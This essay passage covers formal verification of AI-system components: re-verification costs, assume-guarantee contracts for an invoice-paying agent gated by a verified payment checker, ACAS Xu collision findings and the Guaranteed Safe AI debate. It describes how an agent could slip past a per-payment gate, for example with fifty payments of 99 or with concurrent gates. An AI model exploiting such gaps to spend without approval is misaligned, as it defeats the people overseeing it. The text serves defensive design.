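Some proofs remain valid after a change only if they are general enough to cover it. A new model often comes with a new tokenizer vocabulary, which means a new list of merges. The earlier argument that decoding always restores the original text still applies, because it works for any list of merges rather than one particular list.

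The developer still has to check the proof's assumptions after a model swap. If the new model comes with a tool that can send money without going through the gate, the theorem about the gate remains true but no longer protects the company. The new model's requests may also differ, so the developer has to measure again how many harmless ones the gate blocks.

Proofs about ordinary code have to change when the code changes. Delmas and Souyris found that updating them could require help from Astrée's developers. An AI system can now rewrite many proofs in a proof assistant, though this uses tokens. For a gate written in Cedar, a solver can check the new rules automatically. In each case, the developer controls when this work arises and can leave a parser unchanged for years while changing the model every month.

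### A year of updates

To compare the yearly effort, suppose a company uses a small text classifier and a payment gate, both already verified. The following assumptions are only illustrative:

- The company updates its models six times a year. Four of the updates fine-tune the classifier, and two replace it with a newly trained one.
- The classifier's proof covers 10,000 boxes. Each takes an average of one minute on a GPU that costs $2 an hour. Reusing the old proof makes this three times as fast after fine-tuning, but doesn't help after a replacement.
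- After each update, 1% of the boxes fail or remain undecided, and an engineer spends 15 minutes on each. Reviewing and documenting the results takes another 20 hours.
- The company changes the gate's rules four times a year. Each change takes an engineer 8 hours, and the solver's running time is negligible.
- After each model update, an engineer spends 2 hours checking that the gate's assumptions still hold.

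Fully verifying the classifier takes about 167 GPU-hours, and verifying a fine-tuned version takes about 56. Each update also takes 45 hours of an engineer's time, 25 of them spent on failed or undecided boxes.

| Yearly effort | Classifier | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs to redo because of model updates | 6 | 0 |
| GPU time | 556 hours | Negligible |
| GPU cost | $1,111 | Negligible |
| Engineers' time | 270 hours | 44 hours |

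Under these assumptions, the company would have to change the gate's rules more than 32 times a year before the gate took as much of its engineers' time as the classifier. If it updated its models every month instead, the classifier would take 540 hours and the gate 56.

Reusing old proofs saves the company 444 GPU-hours, but these cost less than $900. The engineers' time matters much more, and a faster verifier does little to reduce it. The share of boxes that fail matters most. If it were 5% instead of 1%, engineers would spend 870 hours a year on the classifier. Even 5% is optimistic by current standards, since more than half of the safeNLP boxes failed.

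## Combining verified components into a claim about the whole system

Suppose a company has an agent that reads and pays invoices. The company has formally verified the file parser and the payment gate, but not the language model between them. Each proof rests on assumptions, and the proofs support a claim about the whole system only if the other components satisfy those assumptions.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

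Engineers can organize this check by writing a contract for each component. The contract consists of an assumption about the component's inputs and a guarantee about its behavior when the assumption holds. Two components fit together if the guarantee of one implies the assumption of the other. For example, if a parser guarantees amounts between 0 and 1,000,000 and a gate assumes only that amounts are not negative, the gate's proof applies to everything the parser produces. This method, known as assume-guarantee reasoning, lets engineers replace a component without redoing the other proofs, as long as the new one satisfies the same contract.

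The Ariane 5 failure shows what can happen when engineers reuse a component without checking that its assumptions hold in the new system. Ariane 5 reused code from Ariane 4 that was safe as long as a value related to the rocket's sideways speed stayed within a certain range. The value could not leave that range on Ariane 4, but it could on Ariane 5.

Combining contracts takes more care when components depend on each other in a circle. Suppose one component guarantees that x is 0 if y is 0, and another guarantees that y is 0 if x is 0. These contracts don't guarantee that both values are 0, because x = y = 1 also satisfies them. The usual fix is to make the contracts refer to time. If both values start at 0, and each component guarantees that its output will be 0 at the next step as long as its input has been 0 so far, then both values stay at 0 forever. Agents have this circular dependency,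 because the result of each tool call goes back to the model and influences the next call.

### The invoice agent

The contracts for the invoice agent could look like this:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice parser | The file is shorter than 64 MB | It writes only to its own memory and returns an account number and an amount |
| Language model | None | None, so it may output any text |
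| Request checker | None | It passes on only requests with one account number and one amount that is not negative |
| Payment gate | Requests have this form, only a person can record an approval, and no other code changes the gate's memory | It executes no payment above 100 without approval |

The company first wants to know that no payment above 100 goes out without approval. The request checker ensures that requests have the form the gate assumes, whatever the model writes. The login system has to ensure that only people can record approvals. If the parser runs in the same process as the gate, the parser's proof matters too, because a malicious invoice that overflowed a buffer could otherwise change a stored approval. Other code has to reject files of 64 MB or more. If all these conditions hold and the agent has no other way to send money, the claim follows regardless of what the unverified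 model does.

The company might also want every payment to match the invoice. Nobody has proved that the model copies the account number and amount correctly, so the proofs about the other components don't establish this. The simplest fix is to let the model choose which invoice to pay and have ordinary code copy the details from the parser's output. Every payment would then match an invoice, although the invoice could still be a forgery.

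If the model has to stay in the chain, the company can only measure how often it is right, for example by finding that it copies 999 of 1,000 test invoices correctly. The claim about the whole system is then also an estimate, and it applies only to invoices like the ones in the test. A second check can help. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that the failure rates of two redundant components multiply if the failures are independent. Two monitors that each miss one bad payment in 100 would then together miss one in 10,000. But two language models with similar training may well miss the same payments, and an attacker would look for those.

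### Fifty payments of 99

Even if every contract holds, the company may not get what it wanted. An agent that makes 50 payments of 99 never breaks the limit of 100 per payment, but it spends 4,950 without anyone's approval. The proof about the gate is still correct, but it doesn't cover the total.

To limit the total, the gate has to remember earlier payments:

```
def gate(payment):
    if approved(payment):
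        return "execute"
    if payment.amount > 100 or state.total + payment.amount > 500:
        return "refuse"
    state.total = state.total + payment.amount
    return "execute"
```

Suppose the total resets to 0 every midnight. The proof that unapproved payments never exceed 500 in a day uses the invariant that the total is at most 500. This is true at the start of the day, when the total is 0, and it stays true after every payment because the gate raises the total only if the result is at most 500. For example, the gate would execute five payments of 99, which add up to 495, and refuse a sixth. The proof also relies on the request checker's guarantee, because a payment of −400 would lower the total and make room for more spending.

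The new rule makes the gate harder to verify. If 50 copies of the gate run at the same time, they could all read a total of 0 before any of them updates it, and the agent could spend 4,950 again. Checking and updating the total must therefore be a single step that no other payment can interrupt, and the proof has to cover concurrent programs. If the gate crashes after updating the total but before sending the money, the total will be too high, and the gate may later refuse a legitimate payment. Sending the money first would be worse, because a crash could leave the total too low and allow later payments to exceed the limit.

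A company that uses Cedar would also need a separate proof for the code that calculates the total.

People also have more to approve. If the company normally pays 20 bills a day of 60 each, the old gate would execute all of them, while the new one would execute eight and send the other 12 to a person. A higher limit would avoid these extra approvals but allow larger losses.

Even then, an agent could spend 500 just before midnight and another 500 just after. A limit on any 24-hour period would prevent this, but the gate would have to store the time and amount of each payment. And if the company runs ten agents with separate totals, it could lose 5,000 in a day. It is therefore safer to decide first how much the whole company can afford to lose, and then work out what each gate has to enforce.

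### Collisions in the ACAS Xu system

The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks have a similar gap, because each covers a single decision. One property, for instance, requires the network to advise a turn when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Closed-loop analysis covers the networks and the moving aircraft together, over a series of decisions.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions under ideal conditions, where the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice immediately, and the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed. They defined a collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

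The method works backwards from collisions, much like the calculation of a shield. Bak and Tran divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups by the aircraft's positions, speeds and directions. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They ran the networks on those earlier situations and kept the ones in which the advice would have led to the collision. They repeated this until no situations were left or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometers) apart, where the system is not yet active. Reaching that distance means that an ordinary encounter can end in a collision.

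Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and angles before giving them to the networks, so that there was a finite number of situations to check. The search usually found collisions within a minute that also occurred without the rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder passed 180 degrees, so its numerical value jumped from −180 to 180, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause. This problem would be easy to miss when checking one decision at a time, since either turn might look reasonable by itself.

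Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so the researchers tried restricting the aircraft's speed, which could originally range from 100 to 1,200 feet per second. For speeds between 1,000 and 1,200, they proved in about 32 minutes that the system with rounding is safe. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second (about 1,060 kilometers per hour), they found a collision in the system without rounding. Few operators could accept a collision-avoidance system that is proven safe only at such high speeds.

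The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft each flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second can cross the whole danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could pass too close between checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to cover this.

Simulations would have made the system look much safer. In 1.5 million random encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, an average of 17 ended in a collision. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07. In 150 million such encounters, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

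The collisions show that a long list of proofs about single decisions can leave out the property that matters most. These networks come from an early prototype, so the collisions aren't evidence that any system in use is unsafe.

### The 2026 closed-loop competition

An annual competition compares tools for this kind of analysis. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks, from cruise control to spacecraft docking. The table shows some results for three of the tools.

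| Task | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 6 s | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 6 s | Proved in 2 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 8 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 58 min | Undecided |
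| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

The networks have at most a thousand units, and most proofs cover a few seconds from a small range of starting positions. The set of solved problems is essentially the same as in 2025. As with certified training, how developers train a controller can matter more than the choice of verifier. CORA took about 180 times as long on the ordinary navigation network as on the one trained to be robust.

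Long periods are difficult to verify because the tools overestimate the range of possible positions at every step and carry the excess into the next. In one benchmark, a network must balance a pole on a cart for ten seconds, making a decision every 0.02 seconds. If the tool overestimated the range by 1% per decision, the range would be about 145 times too wide after 500 decisions. CORA could prove this benchmark only after shrinking the range of starting positions to 40% of its original width in each dimension.

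The results also depend on how people describe everything around the network. The competition includes VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. For one starting climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stay apart for ten seconds if the pilot always responds with a medium acceleration. With the same networks, the aircraft come too close if the pilot responds in the worst permitted way.

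Timing can make a similar difference. Three tools proved that a network controls a pendulum correctly when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the network as updating continuously and found that the pendulum then fails to reach the required position in time.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such proofs to advanced AI systems and their effects on the world. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Ideally, the verifier produces a proof, but they also accept a guaranteed limit on the probability of harm or, failing that, an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation.

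The world model is a contract for everything outside the AI system. Bak and Tran's analysis is a small example with the same three parts: an intruder that flies straight, a minimum distance and a backward search. It also shows that a simple world model is better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Real intruders can fly straight, so a collision with such an intruder is a real problem, but a proof that covers only straight flight doesn't rule out a collision with an intruder that turns.

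The main argument for the proposal is that testing can't provide enough confidence in very capable systems. Dalrymple and colleagues say that evaluators studied ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using models in engineering, but bridge engineers work with estimates and safety margins and don't prove that a bridge can never collapse.

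Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk given in a personal capacity, makes three objections:

- The weights of even a fairly small language model are far too numerous for verifiers. Treating floating-point numbers as real numbers would make the conclusions irrelevant.
- A world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world. It would be better to spend that time asking directly what could go wrong.
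- AI could write verified software instead of acting by itself, but such software would not match machine learning at what machine learning does best. It would also be easy to turn an AI tool into an agent, by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds cites this proposal as an example of an unrealistic world model. Biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, so nobody could write the necessary model. Other critics add that a prover would need impossibly detailed measurements of the people and places involved.

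Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it includes everything that can happen, even if it also includes things that can't. Engineers did this for the vehicle that brakes before a wall by assuming weaker brakes than it might really have. This works well for brakes, but a model that includes everything people might do would probably allow almost any outcome, so the verifier could prove very little.

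Supporters also suggest monitoring the world while the system runs and switching to a backup if something happens that the world model excludes. The guarantee depends on that model being right, which nobody can prove, so checking it with a monitor is sensible, although critics find it odd to need one after obtaining a guarantee. A more serious weakness is that the monitor detects a problem only after the model has failed, when it may be too late for the backup to help.

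For DNA synthesis, supporters propose proving a much simpler property, that the machine will make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The proof would need no biology, but the board would still have to judge each sequence, and researchers could not make new ones without approval.

Some supporters agree that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify what makes a conversation safe. They expect it to work better for well-understood systems such as electrical grids. Critics answer that the systems for which the proposal looks feasible are not the ones that need it. I think this objection is the hardest to answer, since many of the greatest dangers that Dalrymple and colleagues describe come from general-purpose systems that deal with people.

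### How the objections apply to bounded components

The objection about weights doesn't apply to a proof about a parser or a gate, because such a proof doesn't involve the weights. The objection applies fully to Kimi K3 but much less to the ACAS Xu networks, which verifiers can handle. The point about floating-point numbers is fair, but verifiers can allow for rounding.

The strength of the objection about world models depends on the property being proved. Proving that a parser never writes outside its buffer requires a model of only the processor's instructions and a few operating-system functions. People designed these and can test the model against the real machine. Proving the payment limit requires a slightly larger model, which includes the login system and the payment tool. If the company wanted a proof that the agent never pays a fraudster, it would have to model how fraudsters deceive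 the people who approve payments. The objection would then apply in full, even though the gate would be just as small.

A gate also avoids the objection about competitiveness, because the company can keep using the most capable model. However, the gate refuses some actions, and on some tasks it refused many. It still works if a tool is turned into an agent, as long as the agent can act only through the gate. But someone else can still run a similar model without one. Verified components protect the people who choose to install them, which is less than Dalrymple and colleagues hoped to achieve.

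### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began under David Dalrymple with a plan close to Guaranteed Safe AI. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that the original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

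In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that new models had repeatedly exceeded expectations. ARIA therefore cancelled a project to train specialized AI for the programme, since general models would probably soon have the necessary skills, and moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the existing ones continue.

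Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as programme director, now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan relied on the possibility that dangerous AI would not become openly available, which recent progress has ruled out. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Its first priority is now cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. This shift towards bounded components is weak evidence that proofs about the wider world are impossible. The stated reasons for it are the speed of AI progress and the lack of political agreement, and no reported attempt at such a proof had failed.

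ARIA's funding call *Safeguarded AI* (2026) asks for machine-checked proofs about important software components and pays a separate team to attack the results. In each eight-week cycle, the builders work for six weeks, the attackers have one week, and everyone reviews the cycle in the last week. ARIA wants the attacks because a specification may be incomplete, the builders may have overlooked a way to attack the system, or an assumption may fail in use.

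The call also leaves out attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with the software supply chain or use physical signals from the hardware. ARIA estimates that attacks on the code itself account for 30 to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Even if verified components stopped all attacks on the code, most of the cost would remain.
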